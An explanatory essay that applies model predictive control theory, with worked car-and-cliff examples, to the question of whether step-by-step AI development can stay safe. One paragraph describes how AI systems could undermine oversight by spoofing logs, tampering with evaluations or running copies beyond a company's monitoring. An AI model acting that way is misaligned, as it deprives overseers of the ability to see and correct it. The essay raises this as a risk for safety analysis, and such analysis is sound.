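# Can step-by-step steering keep AI development safe when the endpoint is unforeseeable?

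## Steering by repeated replanning, and why AI developers do it

People who cannot foresee where a process will end often plan a short way ahead, take one step, look at the result, and plan again. Much of AI development works this way. A company trains a model, tests it, releases it or holds it back, watches what happens, and then decides what to build next, because nobody can say what the last system in the series will be able to do or what the world will look like once it exists. The question is whether the whole process is safe if each step looks safe and the people in charge revise the plan after each one.

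Control engineers, who design the systems that keep aircraft level and chemical plants at the right temperature, have worked on a precise version of this question for about fifty years. They call steering by repeated replanning "model predictive control" (predictive control for short), and they have theorems on when it keeps a machine within its limits and when it fails to. These theorems are about systems like robots and refineries, and whether any of them also holds for AI development depends on its assumptions.

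### Measure, plan, act once, repeat

In a car that drives itself along a motorway, a computer called the controller sets the pedals and the wheel. It measures the car's position and speed, then uses a model of how the car responds to work out the best sequence of commands for the next few seconds. It sends only the first command. A fraction of a second later it measures again, drops the rest of the old plan and computes a new one. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes the same cycle in an industrial plant, where the commands adjust the plant's inputs.

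Replacing a plan soon after it has begun is useful because gusts, wet tarmac and other drivers push the car off the predicted path, and the new plan starts from where the car really is. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes robots in general as running a loop of seeing, thinking and acting, and likens it to the observe-orient-decide-act loop of military strategy and the plan-do-check-act cycle of business. Replanning is therefore not unique to engineering, but engineers added an explicit model, a fixed number of steps to look ahead and written limits, which allow them to prove theorems about it.

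The method came out of oil refining. Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, set out a version in a 1969 thesis proposal. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) recounts from his letters that he was stuck inside the company's New Orleans refinery for three or four months during a strike in 1973. He managed the catalytic cracking department, so he could try the idea on the plant without anyone's permission. A group led by Richalet gave the first public description of working applications in 1976, on a refinery column, a power plant's steam generator and a PVC plant. By the time of Qin and Badgwell's survey, the method had spread to food processing, cars and aerospace, and *Teaching model predictive control* adds power systems and robotics.

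Refineries wanted repeated replanning partly because they lacked good models of their own processes. An older theory, linear quadratic Gaussian control, plans over an infinite future and can stabilize any reasonable linear plant if its model is perfect. Qin and Badgwell report that it had little impact on refining, partly because it generally left out hard limits and partly because nobody had a good enough model. Each processing unit was different, its behaviour drifted as the catalyst aged, and building a model from basic physics cost more than it was worth. AI developers have a worse version of this problem, because there is no physics of the next AI model to build from. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) reports that many practitioners prefer to learn from experiments, human feedback and gradual deployment because they lack the resources and precision for formal analysis.

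A plant often earns most when it runs at its limits, and better steering lets the operator set the target closer to a limit without crossing it. Qin and Badgwell call this the basic economic motivation for the technology. A company competing to release the strongest model has a similar incentive, and a procedure that makes each step look well controlled may encourage it to leave a smaller safety margin.

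### How a series of allowed plans can end in a crash

The *state* is the set of quantities that describe the system now, such as a car's position and speed. An *action* is anything the controller can set, such as brake pressure. The *model* predicts the next state from the current state and the action, written as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), where x is the state, u is the action and k is the step. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that the controller does not set, such as a gust of wind. The *horizon* is the number of steps each plan looks ahead, and a *constraint* is a limit the system must never cross, such as the edge of the road.

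*Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (Fink, 2021) lays out the standard set-up. The controller considers only sequences of actions that keep every predicted state within the constraints up to the horizon. Among these allowed plans, it picks the one with the lowest total penalty, which adds up how far each predicted state lies from the target and how much effort each action takes.

Now suppose the car travels at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and can slow by at most 6 metres a second every second, so it needs 75 metres to stop. A stationary lorry is 90 metres ahead. The controller replans every half second, looks two seconds ahead, and maintains its speed as long as the plan contains no collision. Assume, generously, that it brakes as hard as it can from the one-second mark onward.

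| Time (s) | Distance to lorry (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Does a collision-free two-second plan exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 90 | 30 | 75 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 75 | 30 | 75 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 60 | 30 | 75 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 46 | 27 | 61 | Yes |
| 2.0 | 33 | 24 | 48 | No |

The car hits the lorry at about 13 metres a second, even though four plans in a row were free of collisions and each started from a fresh, accurate measurement. The model was exact and there were no disturbances. The collision became unavoidable just after the half-second mark, but this only became apparent another second and a half later, when the planning failed.

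At a *point of no return*, such as the state at 1.0 seconds, the system has not yet broken a constraint, but no action can prevent it from breaking one later. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, calls such states inevitable collision states and attributes the danger to enforcing constraints only within the planning horizon. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, consider this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control and illustrate it with a car nearing a traffic jam. In another of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help with heating food, and the chatbot suggests taking a bowl. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the bowl may be metal, and the child is about to put it in the microwave.

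The controller in the table lacked *recursive feasibility*, the property that if an allowed plan exists now, one will exist at every later step. Engineers often secure it with a *terminal condition*, a requirement on where each plan ends. The condition can be a set that must contain the last state, or a penalty on that state. For recursive feasibility, engineers usually require the last state to lie in an *invariant set*, a set of states from which some permitted action always keeps the system inside the set. For the car, the states in which it still has room to stop form such a set, because braking keeps it there. If every plan had been required to end in one of those states, the controller would have had to brake by the half-second mark, and the car would have stopped with nothing to spare. Braking to a halt is the *fallback* here, an action known in advance to keep the system safe from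 then on.

### Arriving, and never breaking a limit

A controller can provide two different guarantees. One is *stability*, which means that the system settles at a chosen target and returns there after small disturbances. The other is that the system never breaks a constraint, wherever it goes. Either can hold without the other. A car could circle a roundabout forever without hitting anything, or it could hit two parked vans and still get home.

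With recursive feasibility, an allowed plan exists at every step, so the car never crosses a limit as long as the real car does what the model predicts. This doesn't guarantee that the car reaches its destination. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves recursive feasibility and then points out that the system may still fail to approach its target. To ensure arrival, Fink adds a terminal cost chosen so that the total cost of the best plan cannot rise from one step to the next.

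The separation matters for AI because stability requires a target, and people haven't agreed on one for AI development. A guarantee that constraints will hold requires only a list of things that must never happen. Bajcsy and Fisac make a similar distinction for single AI systems. They put people's values in the objective, which the system should serve as well as it can, and people's critical needs in the constraints. They define safety as meeting those needs at all times. So if the endpoint is unforeseeable, we can't guarantee reaching it, but some guarantee against disaster might still be possible.

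### AI development in the same terms

Before we can ask whether it is possible, we have to say what the state, the actions and the other elements would be. The following is a rough translation.

| In control engineering | In AI development | How clear is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| State | Capabilities, alignment (whether systems do what people intend), security, institutions | Vague: no agreed list, and no unit for most of it |
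| Action | Train, release, delay, restrict | Fairly clear, but many companies and governments act at once |
| Model | Forecasts of what the next system can do and how people will use it | Vague |
| Sensors | Tests, audits, incident reports | Concrete, with blind spots |
| Horizon | About one model generation | Rough |
| Constraint | No irrecoverable catastrophe | Clear as a wish, vague as a boundary |
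| Fallback | Stop training, withdraw a model | Fairly clear for one product, unclear for the whole field |

The biggest problem with applying this method to AI is that the state is vague. A refinery engineer has thermometers and pressure gauges and knows which readings matter, but no instrument measures how well aligned a model is. This makes the constraint vague too. A car's point of no return can be calculated from its speed and brakes, but nobody has a comparable formula for the point after which an AI catastrophe becomes unavoidable.

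Unlike a refinery, an AI system can corrupt the sensors that monitor it. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a researcher at the Future of Life Foundation, takes its title and approach from a book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. It treats companies, regulators and the public as controllers, each of which has to sense, understand, decide and act. AI systems can interfere with all four. Spoofed logs or tampered evaluations would hide a system's behaviour from the company that deploys it, and a copy of an AI agent running somewhere else would escape the company's monitoring. Lobbying could distort a regulator's judgement. The basic theory of predictive control does not account for a plant that works against its own controller.

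*Delay*, the time between a change in the system and the moment a correction takes effect, also matters. Gammelli and colleagues describe a drone that runs several loops at once. The flight controller, the loop closest to the motors, runs about 200 times a second, the path planner about 10 times and the three-dimensional map about twice. In AI, the loop with the most authority, public regulation, is usually the slowest. Leveson notes that safety standards can take years to develop or change, so they may fall behind the technology. Governments can move faster when they already hold the power they need. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made one leading AI company switch off its two top models because of signs that users might be able to jailbreak them (get round their safeguards). *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) cites this episode as a sign that the worry has moved from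 product quality to institutional control.

### The case for borrowing from control theory

Several researchers have argued that AI safety should learn from control theory. Perrier wants formal control theory at the centre of alignment research, arguing that much current work consists of observations about particular models and is hard to generalise. Bajcsy and Fisac want to join the two fields because a chatbot's outputs and its users' responses form a feedback loop. Amo Alonso and Pavone treat a single generative model as a system that a controller can correct while it runs. Of these proposals, only Perrier's extends to regulation and society, and it does so in outline.

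Amo Alonso and Pavone give the best reason for optimism. They observe that engineers controlled jet engines and chemical reactors without ever fully analyzing them, by measuring a few important quantities and correcting those through feedback. Not understanding how a language model works inside therefore doesn't prevent us from controlling it, provided that someone can find and measure the few quantities that matter.

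Critics reply that modern AI is too complex for this treatment because it has billions of parameters and its behaviour emerges unplanned. They also expect that systems given a formal objective will tend to satisfy its letter but miss its purpose. Perrier answers that control theory has tools for handling uncertainty and adversaries, and that predictive control itself works with approximate solutions and short horizons. This is a fair defence of the method's practicality, but it gives less support to the guarantees, as Perrier's own worked example shows. In what Perrier calls a toy model, each training step changes a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) by a chosen correction plus random noise, and a safety score is a weighted sum of those weights plus more noise. Standard theory gives the best possible controller for these equations. But the example assumes that the weighted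 sum is known. Nobody has one for a real language model, and there is little reason to expect safety to depend on the weights so simply.

Calling a release decision an action and an audit a sensor does not show that AI development is safe. The comparison can support that conclusion only once someone has checked that the assumptions behind predictive control hold for AI development. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the usual argument for recursive feasibility "under an exact model and fixed constraints", and notes that disturbances, errors in estimating the state, changing constraints and incompletely solved planning problems all require further analysis. AI development has at least the first three.

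## A controller whose every plan must end somewhere safe

A terminal condition can keep a short-range planner away from points of no return. The proof is short, and it shows that only part of this guarantee depends on having a destination. An example with whole numbers makes the proof and this distinction easier to follow.

### A car, a cliff and a two-step plan

A car is d metres from a cliff. At each step it picks a whole-number speed within 1 of its last speed and moves forward that many metres, so a car that has just moved 4 metres can now move 3, 4 or 5. The only constraint is that d must not fall below 0. To stop from speed v, the car moves v − 1 metres, then v − 2, and so on down to 0, which adds up to v(v − 1)/2 metres. From speed 4 that is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres.

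The car starts at d = 20 with v = 4. Its planner considers every two-step plan that keeps d at or above 0 and picks the one that moves the car farthest. The car makes the first move of that plan, and then the planner repeats this from the car's new state.

| Round | Distance left, d | Last speed, v | Distance needed to stop | Room to spare | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 5, 6 |
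| 2 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 6, 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 15 | −6 | 5, 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 10 | −6 | none |

The second move, of 6 metres, takes the car past its point of no return. It is then 9 metres from the edge and needs 15 to stop. It has broken no constraint, and in round 3 the planner still finds an allowed plan, which would bring the car exactly to the edge at speed 4. Planning fails only in round 4, when the shortest possible pair of moves, 4 and 3, covers 7 metres and only 4 remain. Even if the car keeps braking as hard as it can, it goes over the edge on its fifth move.

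Nothing after the second move could have helped, because no action increases the room to spare, so once it is negative it stays negative. Braking by 1 leaves it unchanged, because the car uses up exactly the distance set aside for stopping. Holding speed v reduces it by v metres, and speeding up reduces it by 2v + 1.

With a terminal condition added, every plan must end in a state where v(v − 1)/2 is at most d. The planner still looks two steps ahead and tries to go as far as it can.

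| Round | Distance left, d | Last speed, v | Room to spare | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 14 | 5, 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5, 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 4, 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3, 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2, 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The car moves 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and stops at the edge. In round 1 the planner rejects the old plan of 5 and 6, because it would end 9 metres from the edge at speed 6.

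Stopping from speed 5 takes five steps, but the planner looks only two steps ahead. The formula v(v − 1)/2 accounts for the later steps by reducing everything that matters about them to a test on the last planned state. A cruder test needs a longer horizon. If every plan had to end with the car stopped, a planner starting at speed 4 would have to look at least four steps ahead to find any allowed plan. Good knowledge of which states are safe can therefore replace some foresight. To a degree, a longer horizon can also replace that knowledge, and some controllers drop the terminal condition and rely on a long horizon alone.

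### The standard theorem

*Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) gathered many earlier results of this kind under a common set of conditions. The version below follows the field's main textbook, *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017).

The model is again xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), and the engineer measures everything from the target, so that the target is the state x = 0. A plan consists of n actions u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁, which lead from the current state x₀ through the predicted states x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. The cost of the plan is

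ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + F(xₙ)

where ℓ is the *stage cost*, the penalty for each step, and F is the terminal cost, charged on the last state. That state must also lie in the *terminal set* T.

| Ingredient | What the theorem assumes about it |
|---|---|
| Dynamics f | Continuous (small changes in state or action have small effects); a system at the target can rest there |
| Constraints | The target satisfies them; the range of actions is bounded |
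| Stage cost ℓ | Continuous; zero at rest on the target, and larger the further away the state is |
| Terminal set T | Lies within the constraints and contains the target; from every state in T, an allowed fallback action leads to a state in T |
| Terminal cost F | Continuous; zero at the target; each fallback action lowers F by at least the stage cost of that step |

One more technical condition is that the best plan's total penalty must not be disproportionately large for states near the target. This holds automatically if T includes some room on every side of the target.

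Under these assumptions, if the controller has an allowed plan at the start, it will have one at every later step, and the target is stable. Both parts of the proof depend on the condition on the fallback. Rawlings (2025) recalls in the lecture *Nonlinear model predictive control* that understanding this condition was a big research challenge for the field.

### Recursive feasibility: shift the plan and add the fallback

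Suppose the controller has an allowed plan u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ that ends in T. It carries out u₀, and the system reaches x₁, as predicted. The controller now needs a new allowed plan of n steps starting from x₁.

The controller can build a new plan from the old one by dropping the first action and keeping the rest, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁. These actions lead through x₂, x₃ and so on to xₙ, and all of those states are allowed because the old plan met the constraints. This leaves the plan one action short. Since xₙ lies in T, there is a fallback action b that is allowed at xₙ and leads to a state in T. Adding b to the end gives a plan that has n steps, breaks no constraint and ends in T. The same construction works at every later step.

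The car with the terminal condition does this. Its first plan is 5, 5. Dropping the first move and adding one step of braking gives 5, 4, which is the plan it chooses in round 2. Shifting again gives 4, 3, then 3, 2, and so on to the edge. In general the controller may find a better plan than the shifted one, but it doesn't need to. The car without the terminal condition can't rely on shifting its plan. After its third move, all that remains of its plan is a move of 4 that ends at the edge at speed 4, and no permitted move can follow that.

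### Stability: a cost that has to fall

A swinging pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still. To prove that it comes to rest, it's enough to know that its energy falls whenever it is moving and reaches its minimum only at rest. A *Lyapunov function* generalizes this use of energy to other systems. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system reaches the target. In predictive control, the cost of the best plan serves as the Lyapunov function.

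Write V(x) for the cost of the best plan from state x, and compare the old plan with the shifted one. The shifted plan no longer pays ℓ(x₀, u₀), because that step is over. It pays for one new step at the end, and its terminal cost is charged on a different state. So its cost is

V(x₀) − ℓ(x₀, u₀) + [ℓ(xₙ, b) + F(xₙ₊₁) − F(xₙ)]

where xₙ₊₁ is the state that the fallback action leads to. By assumption, the fallback lowers F by at least ℓ(xₙ, b), so the bracket is zero or negative. The best plan from x₁ can't cost more than the shifted plan, which gives

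V(x₁) ≤ V(x₀) − ℓ(x₀, u₀)

The best cost, V, therefore falls at each step by at least that step's stage cost, ℓ. Since V never drops below zero, the stage costs over all future steps add up to no more than V(x₀), which is finite. They must therefore shrink towards zero, and because ℓ is small only near the target, the system must approach the target. If the system starts close to the target, it also stays close, because V is small there and cannot rise.

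We can see this with the car by giving it a target, standing still at the edge, and a cost of d + v at every step. The fallback is to brake to speed 1, creep forward a metre at a time, and stop at the edge. The terminal cost is the total cost of following the fallback all the way. The car makes the same moves as before, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the cost of its best plan goes 79, 55, 35, 20, 10, 4, 1, 0. Each drop equals the cost of the step just taken. The first drop, for example, is 24, the cost of being 20 metres away at speed 4.

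### Safety without a destination

The first half of the proof does not use the cost. It holds however the controller picks its plans, even at random, as long as each plan is allowed and ends in T. The goal could even change every round. Similarly, a driver who picked a new destination every minute would never go over a cliff if every plan left room to stop.

The second half depends on the target throughout, because the stage cost measures distance from it and the fallback has to make progress towards it. Braking to a halt works as a fallback for safety but not for stability. A car parked 10 metres short of the edge has a stage cost of 10 at every step, and its terminal cost never falls because it isn't moving. This is why the car needed the creeping fallback.

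To satisfy its constraints, the controller therefore needs only an invariant set, a fallback that keeps the system in that set, and a starting state from which some plan reaches it. People can have all three without knowing where a process will end.

Control researchers already use this separation. *Model Predictive Control with Reach-avoid Analysis* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2023) considers a spacecraft that has to dock with another by reaching a certain position at a certain velocity, within some tolerance. Because that velocity is not zero, the craft cannot stay there, so the paper requires it to reach the docking region in finite time without breaking any constraint on the way, rather than to stabilize there. *Inherently Robust Economic Model Predictive Control Without Dissipativity* (McAllister, 2024) studies controllers that minimize a running cost, such as the cost of energy, instead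 of the distance to a target. Proofs about these controllers often assume dissipativity, a condition that ties the running cost to one best steady state. McAllister shows that a suitable terminal cost and terminal set keep an allowed plan available without that assumption, even under small disturbances.

AI developers revise their aims as they learn, and this half of the theorem allows them to. But a system must be able to stay in an invariant set indefinitely. For the guarantee to carry over to AI development, someone would have to name a condition of the world that people could keep safe for as long as necessary, and the action that would keep it safe. Stopping all training is the obvious candidate. It would qualify only if the halt lasted as long as necessary, the models already in use stayed harmless, and nobody else carried on training.

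A parked car satisfies every constraint, so the safety guarantee alone gives no reason to move. Anyone who wants the benefits of AI also needs some reason to keep developing it.

Finding the safe set can also be hard. The cliff example has a neat formula, but Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, note that a terminal set and terminal cost are often difficult to design in practice, and that simplifying assumptions tend to make the controller overcautious. Ren and colleagues avoid this difficulty by learning from experience. They start with one run known to be safe, such as a very slow lap in a racing car. From that run they compute a set of states from which the car can finish safely, require the plans for the next lap to end in that set, and repeat. They prove that the value of the cost function never rises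 from one lap to the next.

Cautious AI development would ideally work this way, with each safe release widening the range of things known to be safe. But the method assumes that every lap is on the same track and starts from the same place. A new model generation has abilities that the last one lacked, and earlier models have already changed the world it enters. A record of safe releases is some evidence that the next one will be safe, but the proof doesn't apply to it.

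### What the theorem takes for granted

The shifted plan works because the system arrives at x₁, as predicted. If the model is slightly wrong, the system arrives somewhere else, and the rest of the old plan may be unsafe from there. Rawlings and colleagues say that under uncertainty, neither recursive feasibility nor stability is guaranteed.

They also assume that the controller knows the current state exactly. They admit that this is rarely true in practice, but assume it to keep the proofs simple. When the controller has to estimate the state from imperfect sensors, the estimation error adds to the uncertainty. The controller also has to know the limits, which is a problem for a robot in a building it has not mapped.

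The proof also assumes, less obviously, that there is only one decision-maker. The controller chooses u₀, and the system carries out u₀. In round 3, the car with the terminal condition has no room to spare and must slow to 4. If a passenger with a second accelerator held the speed at 5, the car would go over the edge, even though its planner had made no mistake. Engineers use separate theory when they divide a plant among several controllers. In AI development, several companies and governments act at once, and none of them can promise that the others will follow the rest of its plan.

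The basic theorem also assumes fixed dynamics and constraints. Rawlings and colleagues extend it to systems that change over time, with a different safe set for each moment. From any state in one moment's set, some action must lead into the next moment's set. This suits a plant whose catalyst ages in a known way. To use it for AI, people would need to know in advance how the safe set will shrink or grow as the technology changes.

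### Stable in theory, unstable under the smallest error

A small error can do great harm. From round 3 onwards the car has no room to spare. If it slides just ten centimetres too far on its third move, it has 5.9 metres left and needs 6, so it has no allowed plan and will go over.

That failure happens at the edge of what is permitted. In *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*, Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004) demonstrated a different failure by constructing controllers that are provably stable when the model is exact but lose that stability under any error, however small. Their earlier conference paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), traces the problem to limits on the state, or to terminal conditions combined with short horizons. The system can fail to reach its target even though the controller has an allowed plan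 at every step.

Rawlings and colleagues reproduce an example of this by Andrew Teel, one of Grimm's co-authors. The state is a pair of numbers (a, b), and the target is (0, 0). At each step, the controller picks a number u between −1 and 1. Then a becomes a(1 − u) and b becomes r·u, where r is the current distance from the target. The controller plans two steps ahead, and every plan must end exactly at the target. When a is not zero, the only allowed plan is u = 1 followed by u = 0. The first action sets a to zero and b to r, and the second sets b to zero. From (1, 1), the system goes to (0, 1.41) and then to (0, 0).

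Now suppose a small error adds 0.01 to both numbers at every step. After the first action a is 0.01 instead of 0, so the only allowed plan is again u = 1 followed by u = 0. The controller carries out u = 1, and the same thing happens again. Each plan would reach the target in two steps, but the controller carries out only the first step before replanning, and b grows by at least 0.01 each time. After a thousand steps the system is more than 11 units from the target. An error of a billionth would have the same effect, but more slowly.

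The example is artificial, and many practical controllers do better. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, note that Grimm and colleagues' finding does not affect the common case of linear systems with quadratic costs and straight-edged constraints. Rawlings and colleagues give a general test: stability survives sufficiently small errors exactly when the system has a continuous Lyapunov function. In Teel's example, the cost of the best plan jumps when *a* reaches zero, because a whole step drops out of the plan. Passing the test shows that a system can tolerate some error, but not how much.

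The example is a reason to distrust AI development plans whose safe part always lies in the future. Before every release, a company might show that it could carry out a thorough safety programme over the following two years, and each time make the release without carrying out the programme. Even if recursive feasibility kept the safe ending available, the company might never reach it.

### Leaving room for errors of a known size

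If engineers know how large the errors can be, they can design a controller to tolerate the worst case. This approach is called robust predictive control.

Suppose the car can slide up to one metre too far on every move. From speed v it makes v − 1 further moves before it stops, so it must set aside v(v − 1)/2 + (v − 1) metres. From speed 5 that is 14 metres instead of 10. It must also allow for slides during the two planned moves, so its first plan becomes 5, 4 instead of 5, 5, and it starts to brake on its second move, one move earlier than before. If it slides a full metre every time, its moves of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and its five slides add up to 20 metres, and it stops at the edge. If it never slides, it stops short of the edge, with the unused allowance still in front of it.

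Working through every possible sequence of errors soon becomes unmanageable with more complicated systems. Rawlings and colleagues favour a simpler approach. The controller plans a single path as if there were no errors, and a fixed rule pulls the real system back towards that path whenever it strays. The real system can never leave a region around the path, called the *tube*.

Suppose a quantity x changes at each step by the chosen action plus an error between −1 and 1. If the controller follows a fixed list of actions, x can be 10 away from the plan after ten steps, and the deviation can keep growing without limit. If the controller instead corrects half of the deviation at every step, the deviation never exceeds 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. So if x must stay between −10 and 10, the controller plans a path between −8 and 8, and the real system stays within the true limits for any errors in that range.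 Engineers call this *tightening* the constraints. The controller must also keep an action of size 1 in reserve, because correcting half of a deviation of 2 takes that much on top of the plan.

With the tightened limits, the shifted-plan argument applies to the planned path, so recursive feasibility returns. But the engineer must provide three things the basic theorem did not require: a bound on the error that always holds, a correction that shrinks deviations faster than new errors add to them, and enough space inside the limits for the tube. If the errors in x could be as large as 5, the tube would reach 10 in each direction and leave no room for a planned path. If the car could slide 5 metres on each move, it would need 21 metres to be sure of stopping from speed 4, so if it started with 20 metres left, it could not be sure of stopping in time.

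The guarantee also holds only while errors stay within the assumed bound. If an error can be arbitrarily large, no controller can be guaranteed to respect the limits in every case, so engineers settle for respecting them with a chosen probability. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under large disturbances* (2022) notes that the usual designs work only for sufficiently small disturbances and a limited set of starting states, so a controller can run out of allowed plans during operation. Rawlings, in a follow-up lecture, says that every control system fails under large disturbances and gives the tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant as an example. The textbook therefore recommends that designers of robust controllers also consider fault detection and recovery procedures for events outside the assumed bounds.

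AI developers could apply the idea of a tightened constraint now by stopping well short of the capability level they consider dangerous. For that margin to guarantee safety, they would have to put an upper bound on how far the next model could exceed their forecast, in the same units as the margin, and show that they could correct one surprise before the next arrived. Without that bound, the margin still makes an accident less likely, but nobody can calculate how wide it needs to be.

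## A controller that relies on looking far enough ahead

Engineers often leave out the terminal condition. Köhler and Allgöwer (2021), in *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost*, say this is because one is difficult to design. A terminal condition can also leave the controller with no allowed plan. *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers* (2026) simulates a controller for a pair of water tanks. When the controller had to end every plan exactly at the target, it found an allowed plan only if the horizon was long enough and the pump limits were loose enough. Without that requirement, it always found one.

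A controller with no terminal condition can still be safe if it looks far enough ahead. The example of the car at the cliff shows how far ahead it must look.

### A speed limit and a horizon to match

Suppose the car has a top speed of 5 metres per step, the planner looks five steps ahead, and a plan may now end anywhere on land. After the first move of any allowed plan, the car's speed is at most 5 and four planned moves remain. Braking as hard as possible from speed 5, the car would move 4, 3, 2 and then 1 metres, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The remaining planned moves can't brake harder than that, so they cover at least the car's stopping distance. Because they also stay on land, the car has room to stop, and the planner will find an allowed plan at the next step too. A terminal condition would add nothing, because every plan already includes enough time to stop.

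With a horizon of four steps, the argument fails by one metre. A car 14 metres from the edge at speed 5 is allowed to plan moves of 5, 4, 3 and 2 metres, which take it exactly to the edge. After the first move, it has 9 metres left but needs 10 to stop.

In general, this car is safe if its top speed is at most the number of steps in the horizon. The two-step planner that went over the cliff would have been safe with a top speed of 2. Without a top speed, no fixed horizon is long enough. The engineer now needs only an upper limit on how long stopping can take, instead of a formula for the safe states.

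Grüne gives the general version in *NMPC without terminal constraints* (2012), and it goes back to a thesis by Eric Kerrigan. The set of states from which an allowed plan of n steps exists can only shrink as n grows, because a longer plan is harder to complete. If the set stops shrinking at some length, a horizon one step longer guarantees recursive feasibility. For the car with a top speed of 5, it stops shrinking at four steps. The proof uses no target or cost, and it holds for any allowed plan, not just the best one. However, Grüne notes in *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (2013) that it is hard to verify that the set has stopped shrinking.

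Grüne's own demonstration is a simulated swarm of 64 points that must pass three obstacles without touching them or each other. Each point has a top speed of 1 unit per second and can brake at 12 units per second squared, so it can stop in about 0.08 seconds. The controller looks about a tenth of a second ahead, uses no terminal condition and always finds an allowed plan. Grüne conjectures that the set of workable states stops shrinking here too, but at the time nobody had checked this rigorously.

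### How far ahead is far enough to arrive

The swarm also reached its destination, which requires more than having enough time to stop. In the theorem with a terminal condition, the cost of the best plan, V, fell at every step by at least the full stage cost ℓ. Without a terminal cost, this almost never happens, because the controller adds a new step at the far end when it shifts its plan, and no drop in terminal cost offsets the cost of that step. V could fall by the full stage cost only if the short-range controller happened to act exactly like one that plans over an infinite future.

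Grüne and his co-authors therefore use a weaker condition:

V(x₁) ≤ V(x₀) − α·ℓ(x₀, u₀)

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. This is enough for stability, because V still falls at every step until the system reaches the target. It also limits waste, since the total cost over all time is at most 1/α times the lowest possible. An α of 0.5 means at most double the ideal cost.

Whether such an α exists depends on a second number, γ. The cost of the best plan, however long, must never exceed γ times the lowest possible cost of a single step from the current state. γ measures how hard it is to bring the system back. If the controller can cut the stage cost by a tenth at every step, the costs add up to at most 10 times the first one, so γ is 10. γ is also 10 if the first step of the recovery costs five times the minimum and each later step costs half as much as the one before.

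To see how γ sets the horizon, suppose it is 5. At every point along the best plan, the next step then accounts for at least a fifth of the remaining cost, so after enough steps almost none is left. A long plan therefore ends near the target even if it isn't required to, and the extra step at the end adds very little cost.

Working this out in full, Grüne and his co-authors proved that the system is stable if the horizon N satisfies

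N > 2 + ln(γ − 1) / (ln γ − ln(γ − 1))

| γ | Shortest guaranteed horizon N | Total cost at that horizon, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 times the ideal |
| 5 | 9 | 5.2 times the ideal |
| 10 | 23 | 59 times the ideal |

N counts the current state, so a horizon of 3 covers two moves. The cost guarantee is poor at the shortest horizon but improves quickly. For γ = 5, looking 11 steps ahead instead of 9 brings the guaranteed cost below twice the ideal.

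Better proofs have shortened these horizons. For γ = 10, the simplest argument in Grüne's survey gives 91 steps, a more careful one gives about 45, and the formula above gives 23. The formula can't be improved using γ alone, because for any shorter horizon, at least one system with that γ never settles at its target.

Knowing more about the system can help, though. Grüne shows that a system doesn't need a long horizon just because it improves slowly. If the cost can fall by the same fraction at every step from the start, a horizon of N = 2 is enough, however small the fraction. The systems that need a long horizon are those whose cost has to rise before it can fall, since a short plan would include the rise but leave out the later benefit.

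Computing γ is difficult in general, and the horizon derived from it can be much longer than necessary. Braun, Pannek and Worthmann (2012), in *Predictive Control Algorithms*, estimated the equivalent quantity for a model of an electrical generator by solving the planning problem from a large grid of starting states. Using that estimate, the formula gave a required horizon of 2.6 time units. When they checked directly whether V fell from each state on the grid, a horizon of 0.45 was enough.

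### Replanning too often

Braun and colleagues proved that, for any fixed horizon, this type of stability guarantee fails if the controller replans too often, even though more frequent replanning might seem only to make a controller safer. With their generator, carrying out half of each plan before replanning cut the horizon needed for the guarantee from 2.6 to 1.25.

A system that loses the guarantee can fail, but it doesn't always. Teel's controller drifted away from its target under errors of 0.01. If it had carried out both steps of each plan before replanning, it would have stayed within 0.04 of the target from the second step on.

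A controller that carries out more of its plan before replanning reacts later to disturbances. Braun and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the controller follows its plan only until V has fallen enough, then replans. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule by finishing the safety work promised in a plan before revising the plan, unless new evidence of danger came in.

### Points of no return near the edge

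Grüne's formula assumes that the whole constraint set is invariant. Pannek and Worthmann (2014), in *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints*, make the same assumption explicitly to rule out dead ends. The cliff violates this assumption, because a car still on land may already be unable to stop. So the formula shows how to reach a target when there are no points of no return.

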